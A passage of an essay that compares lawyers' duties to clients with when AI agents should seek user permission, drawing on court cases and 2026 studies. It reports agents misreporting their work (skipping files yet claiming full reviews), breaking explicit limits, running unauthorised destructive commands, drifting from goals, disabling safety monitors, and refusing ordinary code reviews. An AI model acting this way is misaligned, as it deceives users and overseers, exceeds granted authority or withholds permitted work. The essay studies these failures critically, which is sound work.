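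A firm can give its agent similar limits. The agent might answer questions about deliveries, returns and opening hours from the firm's published pages, but only draft replies about injuries, disputes, politics or named people. It can also introduce itself as the firm's AI assistant, so that readers know it isn't the firm itself speaking, just as jurors know that a lawyer isn't the client. The label won't necessarily remove the firm's responsibility. Air Canada still had to pay Moffatt, who was plainly talking to a chatbot.

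Approval also depends on people reading what they approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, one of which was sending or publishing information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

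The figures cover publishing, spending, deleting and reading private data, and nobody's real reputation was at risk. Still, they suggest that asking the user whether the agent may "reply to the customer" offers little protection. An agent can show its user the full text and say who will see it, just as a press officer would show the chief executive the quotation itself.

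## Giving up or changing the goal

A user can find a post or a signed contract afterwards, but an agent that gives up on a task may leave nothing to find. The user may learn of it only when, for example, an expected refund never arrives.

Clients can give up in several ways, some more visible than others. A defendant pleads guilty in open court. Someone who drops a lawsuit usually has to file a paper, and can sometimes sue again later. But a convicted defendant can lose an appeal because nobody acts before the deadline. The decision belongs to the client in each case, but a judge checks that the client made it only when the client pleads guilty. An AI agent that gives up will usually resemble a lawyer who lets the deadline for an appeal pass.

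### Appeals that nobody filed

Lucio Flores-Ortega pleaded guilty to second-degree murder in California in October 1993. On 10 November a judge sentenced him to fifteen years to life and told him he had 60 days to appeal. His public defender, Nancy Kops, wrote "bring appeal papers" in her file, but nobody filed a notice of appeal in time. Flores-Ortega apparently spent the first 90 days in a lockup where he could not contact her. When he tried to file the notice himself in March, the court clerk rejected it as late.

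A notice of appeal is generally a single sentence and contains no arguments. Flores-Ortega believed that his lawyer, Kops, had promised to file one, but she did not remember the conversation. A magistrate judge could not find that she had made the promise, but he found clearly that Flores-Ortega had never agreed to go without an appeal.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roe v. Flores-Ortega* (2000), Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that a lawyer whose client asks for an appeal must file the notice. Not filing can't be a strategic decision, because filing is "a purely ministerial task". A client who told the lawyer not to appeal can't later complain that the lawyer didn't file. If the client has said nothing clear, the lawyer must consult him whenever a sensible defendant would want to appeal or this one has shown interest. Consulting means explaining the advantages and disadvantages of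 an appeal and making a reasonable effort to find out what the client wants. O'Connor expected the duty to arise in the vast majority of cases. Her example of an exception was a client who pleads guilty expecting a two-year sentence, receives it and shows no interest in appealing.

The federal appeals courts in Boston and for the western states had required lawyers to file an appeal unless the client told them not to. O'Connor thought this too rigid for a constitutional rule and sent the case back to determine what Kops had told her client. Justice David Souter, joined by two others, would have required lawyers to consult their clients almost always. He pointed out that letting the deadline to appeal pass without advising the client serves no strategy, and that a five-minute conversation would sometimes be enough.

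In *Garza v. Idaho* (2019), Gilberto Garza had signed two plea agreements in which he waived his right to appeal. After receiving the ten-year sentence he had bargained for, he told his lawyer to appeal and, by his own account, kept reminding him by phone and letter. The lawyer replied that an appeal was "problematic" because of the waiver, and the deadline passed. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Garza, who did not have to show that his appeal had any merit. Justice Sotomayor wrote that even the broadest waiver leaves some claims open, such as a claim that the defendant did not understand what he was signing. She relied on the division of authority in *Jones v. Barnes*, under which the lawyer chooses the arguments but only the client decides whether to appeal.

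The two cases show that an agent can abandon its principal's goal without deciding to. The five questions for an AI agent cover actions it is about to take. The agent should also apply them to doing nothing, and find out what the user will permanently lose if nothing happens by a certain date. The rule that O'Connor rejected for lawyers suits software better. An agent can file a one-sentence notice of appeal with almost no effort, and the user can normally withdraw the appeal later, but a missed deadline is very hard to repair.

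### Four ways to abandon a goal

Letting a deadline pass is one way of stopping a task. An agent can also keep working but abandon the user's goal, by doing less than the user asked, pursuing something else, or ignoring a limit in the request.

| What the agent does | Example | Closest case in legal work |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the task | Lets a refund claim lapse | A lawyer never files the appeal |
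| Silently does a smaller task | Checks 30 of 50 contracts and reports on "the contracts" | A lawyer sues for medical bills but leaves out lost wages |
| Replaces the goal | Seeks store credit when the user wanted cash | McCoy's lawyer seeks a life sentence instead of an acquittal |
| Drops a limit | Spends $140 after the user said $100 | A lawyer settles below the client's minimum |

Under Rule 1.2, a lawyer may do a smaller job if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. A lawyer may not choose the other three acts, but can sometimes leave a case.

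An agent can still change its methods, such as giving up on a company's phone line and writing an email, much as a lawyer can drop a weak argument. But it can make almost any change look like a change of method by describing the goal broadly enough, as the court did with Rosemond's wish to avoid shame. Suppose an agent has 50 contracts to read and stops after 30. That is a sensible method if the user wanted to know whether any of them mentions a certain supplier and the thirtieth one does. If the user wanted to know what all 50 require, the agent has done a smaller task than the one it was given. The agent should use the user's description of the task, not whichever description makes its work look complete.

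### A $600 refund

Suppose a travel company cancels a booking, and the customer asks an AI agent to recover the $600 she paid. The agent can decide on its own whom to write to, which receipts to attach and which arguments to make. If it thinks a complaint about the company's confusing website is weak, it can leave it out and rely on the cancellation.

The company then offers $350 if she drops the rest. The agent can reply that she paid $600 and ask for more. It can also ask the company to pay the $350 now and leave the other $250 in dispute, and it can accept that payment without asking her. But taking $350 as full settlement gives up a claim, so she has to agree to it. She also has to agree before the agent turns the offer down for good. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think an agent that meets an unapproved commitment should state the consequences and request explicit approval, which blocks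 that one step without ending the task.

The agent's message should include its estimate of the odds. If she has a 40% chance of getting the full $600 by persisting and would otherwise get nothing, persisting is worth $240 on average, which is less than the $350 offer. At 70% it is worth $420, which is more. The agent may know the odds better than she does, but she knows whether she needs the money this week, or would rather risk getting nothing than let the company keep $250.

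If the offer expires at midnight and she doesn't answer, the agent should try another way of reaching her and ask the company for more time. If neither works, it should let the offer lapse. With a 40% chance of getting the full $600, she loses $110 on average because of the consent rule. An agent may buy a $400 ticket while its user sleeps if the fare is about to rise, because the user asked for a ticket and gets one. But this customer asked for $600, so only she can decide whether to accept $350. She could have avoided the problem by telling the agent at the start to accept anything above $300.

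But if a form is due at midnight and the company will reject any later claim, the agent should submit it for the full $600 and tell her afterwards, because her silence gives no reason to think she has changed her mind. A $25 fee would be worth paying to keep a claim worth $240, unless she has forbidden it. The agent must not make up facts to fill a blank. If the form would also release the company from other claims, the agent should instead send an ordinary letter before midnight claiming the $600.

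Armesto and Kolb suggest letting an agent draft a message but not send it. That suits an apology, but if a claim form is due at midnight, leaving it unsent has the same effect as Kops's note in her file. A user who allows only drafts should therefore also say what the agent may do if she doesn't reply, such as submit any claim form an hour before it is due.

### Agents that drift to another goal

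In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long task. Language models managed investments for a fictional hedge fund and were told to maximise profit, while news items and messages from stakeholders pressed them to buy shares in low-emission companies. The researchers measured drift by the proportion of money in the wrong companies. Over 30 rounds, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, and the newer models hardly did.

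The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and had another model, which could see the earlier record, take over for ten more. Two models that had kept to the goal on their own, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit. These models date from 2025 or earlier and the money was imaginary, but agents often continue work that another agent began. An agent that does so should go back to what the user asked for before it relies on its predecessor's record.

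In a harder version, the instructions set low emissions as a temporary goal and profit as the final one. Most models recognised when the goal had changed and put new money into profitable shares, but many kept the low-emission shares they already held, although the instructions required them to use the entire budget. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), drift through inaction is the more frequent kind. It is easy to miss because every new trade looks right.

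Principals can also change their goals, and an agent that keeps pursuing the old one is then pursuing the wrong goal. Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions halfway through some runs, replacing the goal of profit with low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A real user would probably have announced the change in a message, but the researchers did not.

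### Smaller tasks and false reports

The evidence that agents silently do less than the user asked is stronger and more recent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's code for security problems or checking a set of mathematical proofs. Every model could handle all the files for a job at once, and the researchers did nothing to obstruct the agents. They then compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened, leniently counting a file as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it.

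Agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. In 622 of those runs, the agent misled the user in its report, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the skipped files.

| Model | Runs with skipped files | Agent admitted it | Agent didn't mention it | Agent claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
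| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

A language model sorted the reports into the last three columns, but the counts of skipped files came directly from the logs. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Reading selectively can be reasonable, and if an agent says which files it skipped, the user can ask it to read the rest.

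The same problem occurs in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had given to software developers. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true. They also studied disputes in which the agent admitted a mistake after the user challenged it, and most of the faulty claims in these disputes overstated success. In one case, an agent announced a fix for missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Correcting these mistakes took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. Those figures cover only the mistakes that users caught.

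An agent's admission of failure seems much more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build and improve other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they fit agents' incentives, since few gain anything by pretending to have failed.

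Developers may be creating those incentives. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that common tests score only whether the agent finished the task, so an agent can score better by guessing than by stopping to ask. They cite a finding that tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card number.

### Limits that agents drop

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 moments when the developer objected to what the agent had done. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some developers had asked for a small change and got a large one, and in severe cases agents ran destructive commands that nobody had authorised. In about 23%, the agent had given a false report of its own work. Objections became less frequent over time,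 but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. These percentages are shares of objections, not of sessions, and they exclude any violations that developers didn't notice.

Agents sometimes break a limit because it is lost when their conversation is summarized. Software that runs long tasks regularly replaces the earlier conversation with a short summary, so that the model has less to process. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it could see the full conversation, but after a summary, models broke it 30% of the time. For a $100 limit on purchases, the figure was 43%. Models that were never given the rule did what it prohibited in 47% of runs, so summarizing removed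 much of the rule's effect.

Chen kept the summaries short, in line with guidance for software in everyday use, though longer ones preserved the rules more often. Violations fell back to zero when Chen's software reinserted the rule after every summary, which added only a few dozen words. The terms of any standing authority should also be reinserted, because a summary that keeps "may buy supplies" but loses "up to $100" gives the agent a permission that its principal never gave.

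Other cases are harder to explain. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during routine coding work, and that the company could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

### When an agent may stop

The principal does not fully control whether the work continues. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer must withdraw if carrying on would break the law, and may withdraw if a client keeps using the lawyer's services for what looks like fraud. A lawyer who leaves must still give reasonable notice, allow time to find a replacement and hand over the client's papers. An appointed lawyer who thinks an appeal is frivolous can ask the court under *Anders* for permission to withdraw, but must first point out anything in the record that might support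 the appeal.

Thomas's dissent in *Garza* relies partly on this freedom. He thought Garza's lawyer had reasonably declined to attack a sentence that Garza had bargained for, since an appeal might have endangered the bargain. The trial judge had remarked that the crimes, taken separately, might have deserved more than ten years. That risk is a serious reason to advise a client against appealing, but a much weaker reason to let the deadline pass, because telling a client that an appeal is problematic doesn't tell him that nobody will file it.

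An AI agent can follow the same division. If the customer cancelled the booking herself and tells the agent to write on the form that the company did, the agent should refuse. But it should tell her well before midnight and leave her the rest of the form, so that she can file an honest claim on her own. That way, the agent stops its own work without giving up her claim.

Some refusals will be mistaken. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three code reviews outright, although a security audit and a check before a software release are ordinary jobs. Such a refusal inconveniences the user, who still knows that nobody has done the review and can give it to another agent. A user who receives a false report of a full review has no reason to look further.

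Stopping halfway can also do damage. An agent that halts a payroll run after paying half the staff, or a file move after deleting the originals, may leave things worse than if it had never started. Unless continuing is dangerous, it should finish or reverse the current step and then report where it stopped. A lawyer in the middle of a case may likewise need the judge's permission to withdraw.

An agent's freedom to stop does not let it pursue a different goal. If an agent managing a hedge fund's money concluded that the fund's investments were harming the climate, it could tell the manager that it would not make a particular trade. But if it quietly moved the money into low-emission shares, it would be acting like McCoy's lawyer, who chose a defensible goal that his client had refused.

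## What AI developers, users and agents treat as needing permission

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models should not pursue it by themselves. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the models and from users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions of every sort. An agent that secretly moved a hedge fund's money into low-emission shares against the fund manager's instructions would therefore also break OpenAI's rules.

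Published rules like this show what developers want from agents. Surveys and experiments show what users say and approve, and tests show what agents do. This evidence can reveal which reasons for asking permission influence people and agents, but not which reason is right. If nine in ten users want an agent to ask before it deletes a folder, some may want this because the folder is valuable, some because nobody could recover it, and others because they never mentioned it. The tenth may not care about the folder, and an agent working for her should follow her view.

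### OpenAI's five values

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions. The new version groups the guidance under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises.

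| Value | What OpenAI means by it | Closest reason for asking the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | The principal sets the goal |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences | High stakes |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | None, but it gives the principal a chance to object |
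| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Choosing has value in itself |
| Care | Consider everyone affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work | None, since it mostly concerns the quality of the work and other people |

OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation, so its approach is closest to the view that clients set their own goals. The five values don't include permanence or giving up a right. Both could still matter as consequences a model can foresee, but only because of the harm they might cause.

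In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told models to control side effects, meaning effects of their work that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's later explanation also has models control their effects on the real world, while filling in details on their own. This roughly matches the division in Rule 1.2, where the lawyer chooses the means.

The 2025 version also aimed to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Israel suspected that lawyers keep some decisions for themselves partly to avoid embarrassment, and a company that writes rules for its agents has a similar interest. It may care more that an agent asks before doing something that could draw bad publicity, such as publishing an offensive post, than before doing something that would harm only the user, such as accepting a bad arbitration clause.

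A lawyer's client also has more control than an AI agent's user in one respect. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A developer could presumably decide how often its shopping agent asks the user for approval, unless OpenAI's limits prevent it. Rule 1.2 gives no company between the client and the lawyer that power, although Connecticut's rule on insurers comes close.

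The new version also covers how a model should use past conversations, stored memories and other context to work out what people want. This should help an agent predict its user's choices, but predicting a choice doesn't give the agent permission to make it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have answers that several reasons would support, so they teach little about hard cases. They also can't show which principle OpenAI relies on. An agent that asks before permanently deleting a valuable folder nobody mentioned would satisfy almost every view of what a principal should decide.

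### Permission settings in AI products

Whether an action can be undone matters more in the controls that developers build into their products. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub's coding agent can save its work to a separate branch of a project but can't write directly to the main version. A developer can easily throw away a bad branch. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits what a mistake can damage. Both controls reduce permanent losses, so the agent needs to ask permission less often.

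Other settings list permitted actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users allow, forbid or require approval for particular tools, commands, folders and websites, according to Yan. These lists define precisely what an agent can access, but they don't distinguish its actions by legal effect. Permission to use a shop's website, for example, would cover both an ordinary refund form and one that also releases the user's claims.

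To describe actions in terms that people without technical training would recognise, Yan collected 538 tools that agents can use and sorted them by type of action, sensitivity of the data, and whether they affect other people, money or the physical world. The nine named types include reading, deleting, sending, spending and handling passwords or identity, but none is for agreeing to something or giving something up. Accepting an arbitration clause would fall under a catch-all type, or under the type assigned to the tool that clicked the button.

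This is reasonable for a list drawn from software, because software tools are described by what they do to data or devices. But a user who set a careful rule for every type on the list would still have no rule about settling a claim.

### Rules that users write

Yan's experiment compared three ways for people without software backgrounds to give permission to a simulated agent. One group of 34 approved or refused every action. For another 44, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The remaining 35 wrote four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

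People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for people with the AI model. After adjustment for the actions and their order, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the people who approved each action and 14.5 points behind those with the AI model, though the second gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group.

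The rules did little to stop overreach because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" and ten were "allow", and people approved most of the overreach that went ahead. Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached a prompt, compared with 40% for people who saw every action.

Yan's design can't show what caused that difference. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety. People who chose "never" also didn't see the prompts, which left a more permissive group to answer them. Their absence can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-writing group let more overreach through even after counting everything that "never" blocked. Yan also added more people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at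 random.

For private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and then approved most of the requests, while only ten chose "never". Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, though people did not know this when they wrote the rule. Still, the "ask" rule gave them less protection than they probably expected, and they reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did.

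People also contradicted their earlier answers. Before the task, they had judged examples of what an agent should do. In 56 cases, the agent later asked someone, under an "ask" rule, about an action to which that person had answered "never", and in 24 of those cases the person approved it. A judge taking a guilty plea checks that the defendant means it, but an approval button includes no such check unless someone designs one.

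### Which overreach people approved

The seven overreaching actions differ in ways that are relevant to the dispute between the principles. The table gives the share of people who approved each action when asked.

| Overreaching action | Approved every action | AI model screened actions | Wrote rules and chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
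| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

All three groups were least willing to allow the public post. They treated permanently deleting a file much like spending $12 or $25. Like the post, the phone call spoke for the user, but it told the airport almost nothing new about them, and nearly everyone allowed it. These results fit the idea that people want control over what others learn about them. They give little support to the idea that permanence alone is a reason to require permission.

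But seven actions are too few to settle the question. An old timesheet is worth little, so its permanent loss may not have bothered anyone. A post saying that someone is away from home could invite a burglar, so it involves risk as well as speaking for the user. The money and the accounts were also imaginary, and none of the seven actions, as the participants saw them, involved giving up a legal claim.

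### What software developers refuse

Salerno and colleagues studied people who use coding agents at work. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns held more widely. The 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the survey's questions about those requests.

Nearly all of them (98%) were more willing than usual to let an agent read files without changing them. For deleting files, 69% were less willing than usual and another 23% would never allow it. They were stricter about private information and control of the computer. About 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, 59% would never share email or other personal information, and 56% would never let it act as the computer's administrator.

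Fewer than half as many people ruled out deletion as ruled out access to personal information, even though deletion is the obvious irreversible act. One reason may be that programmers keep copies. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's entire main drive, relied on backups and on software that records every version of a project. Disclosure is harder to undo, because nobody can make a company forget what it has read. So permanence may still matter to these developers, if it is judged by what they could recover.

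Scope also mattered, with 67% less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task and 81% more willing when the agent's access had clear limits. Developers who judge requests this way are roughly applying agency law's test of which steps a task reasonably includes.

The answers are less reliable as a guide to behaviour. Nearly half the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee pointed out that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for requests from Claude Code. A high approval rate might mean that the requests are reasonable, that people have stopped reading them, or both.

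The study recruited people through the researchers' contacts and social media, and more than half the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Respondents who refused to share "sensitive data" may have been protecting their employer's secrets more than their own. The survey respondents were also choosing what an agent could access, not which decisions it could make. Someone who would never let an agent read her email might let it settle a $40 dispute, and someone else might do the opposite.

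### Predicting what users will permit

People differ over privacy, but their choices are regular enough to predict. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by telling it which of their data it could share, in settings such as health, finance and entertainment. Their choices depended on the setting, the type of data and how much they cared about privacy. Within a setting, each person was fairly consistent and often agreed with other people.

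The researchers then built a system that predicted these choices from a person's earlier answers and the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the predictions it was confident about. With no earlier answers from the person, it was right 66.9% of the time.

These figures help to show when an agent can rely on a prediction instead of asking the user. Suppose a question costs the user $2 of attention and the system's mistakes are spread evenly. An agent that is wrong 14.9% of the time should ask before sharing anything if a mistake would cost more than about $13. For confident predictions, which are wrong 5.6% of the time, the threshold rises to about $36. Wrongly sharing a frequent-flyer number would probably cost less than that, and wrongly sharing a medical record would probably cost more. Many users would not leave the medical record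 to a calculation, since more than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data.

### DelegationBench

An agent's behaviour is easier to test than a person's because a researcher can give it the same situation twice with one detail changed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each contains a user's instruction, some context and an action the agent might take. The model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ten models from five families answered every scenario five times.

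Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, twelve for each of four features. The table shows how much less often a model acted, as a share of runs, when one feature changed.

| Feature | What changes within a pair | Fall in how often the model acted |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The user no longer asked for the action | 78.3 to 100 points |
| Permanence | The agent can no longer undo the action | 16.7 to 63.3 points |
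| Stakes | A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 points |
| Visibility | Other people will see the result | Up to 16.7 points, with a slight rise for one model |

Scope had by far the largest effect. In one pair of cases, the agent can move a meeting to three o'clock. In the first case, the user has asked for that. In the second, the user has only asked the agent to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. Models nearly always moved the meeting in the first case, and in pairs like this one they nearly always held back in the second.

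Three computer-science students who had not helped write the scenarios also judged them, and were less strict about scope. The share of their votes for acting fell from 81% to 53% when the user hadn't asked for the action, but a majority still favoured acting in eight of the twelve cases. Their view is closer to how the law treats lawyers, who take many steps that the client never mentioned, such as agreeing to a trial date. A model that treats every unrequested step as forbidden is more cautious than a lawyer.

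The small effect of visibility may not conflict with Yan's finding that people resist public posts, because visibility is a cruder feature than whether an action reveals something personal about the user. A colleague can see that a meeting has moved without learning anything personal. Models that ignored visibility may have done so because it mattered little who saw the result.

The results for permanence and stakes should be read with more caution. Pochampally reviewed the 24 pairs for those two features and found that 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the remaining pairs, the effect of stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The results for each feature also come from only three groups of similar situations. The ranges in the table are therefore better evidence about these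 scenarios than about how permanence and stakes rank in general.

The students are also a weak standard. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on whether the agent should act and 0.44 on which of the four responses it should give, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were unanimous on 79 of the 156 scenarios. Three technically trained students can't represent the public, and Pochampally treats their answers as a reference point, not as the truth.

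Agreement with people can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that asked for permission whenever a scenario contained one of 14 risky-sounding words, and for information when it contained one of 15 phrases suggesting a missing fact. The rule agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs, compared with 22 to 34 for the models. It often gave the students' answer without responding to the detail that was supposed to matter, just as a lawyer could guess most of the decisions that belong to the client without knowing why they do.

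### Judging an action and taking it

All ten models asked less often when they had to do the work themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Pochampally turned the 48 scenarios most useful for comparison into tasks with simulated tools, in which the model saw no proposed action but could still ask the user a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The figures were 23.3% and 16.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 19.2% and 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

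This result shows that asking a model whether it would check with its user is a poor way to find out whether it will. It doesn't prove that the models overreached more when they acted, because a model that chooses its own action can pick a safer one that needs no permission, such as moving a file to the trash. The instructions had also changed, and the second test never mentioned permission.

Pochampally also asked the question in five ways that should have meant the same thing. One model's rate of acting varied by as much as 52.5 points across them, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2. A company that tests an agent with only one wording could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about it.

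When the model made a plain request for permission and the user said "yes", it acted in 117 of 120 cases. A "yes" was often ambiguous to the model when the question also offered an alternative or asked about timing. An agent asking permission to settle a claim should therefore not ask "Shall I accept the $350, or wait until Friday?" if the user might answer "yes".

Pochampally also describes *AuthorizationBench*, a test of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. The four models tested did so in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, more often under ordinary pressure to finish a task than when someone had planted malicious instructions. Agents that asked the user first exceeded their authority less often, but asking may not be the cause, since a cautious agent might both ask more and overreach less. In other tests that Pochampally cites, models held back authorised work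 because it looked risky.

### Written rules

The models did much better when a stated policy settled whether to act or ask. Pochampally gave three of them such cases, and they were right between 97.3% and 100% of the time. All six errors were unnecessary questions. In 17 decisions adapted from a retail customer service test, none of the three models attempted anything unauthorised.

Rules are harder to apply in real work than in these cases, where the policy was short, clear and in front of the model when it decided. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. Chen found that summaries can drop a rule during a long task. Software also has to recognise which rule applies. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the model that sorted the tools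 failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered.

Even so, the two experiments suggest that agents follow a clear rule well, at least in short tasks, but only 26 of the 140 rules that Yan's participants wrote settled anything in advance. Narrower rules might help. Sending and publishing include both a reply about opening hours and a post about a divorce, so it's hard to choose a firmer rule for them than "Ask before sending or publishing". "Never post about my private life" is easier to decide once, and it gives the agent a clear rule to follow. Yan didn't test narrower rules, so it's unknown whether people would write them.

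### Giving up a right

None of these sources treats giving up a legal right as a separate reason for asking permission. This is only weak evidence against the waiver view, because people who build and study agents mostly think about files, messages and payments. Much of the research concerns programming, where a typical mistake breaks something and rarely gives up a legal claim. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had asked users about agents accepting a release or an arbitration clause and found that nobody cared.

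Comparing two refund offers could test whether people want an agent to ask before giving up a user's claims. Suppose an agent is seeking an $80 refund for a faulty heater, and an engineer has inspected the house and found no damage. In the first offer, the shop pays the $80 and the refund is final. In the second, the shop pays the same $80, also final, but only if the user gives up every claim about the heater. Since the heater damaged nothing, the user should lose nothing by agreeing. If people wanted the agent to ask before accepting the second offer but not the first, money and permanence could not easily explain the difference.
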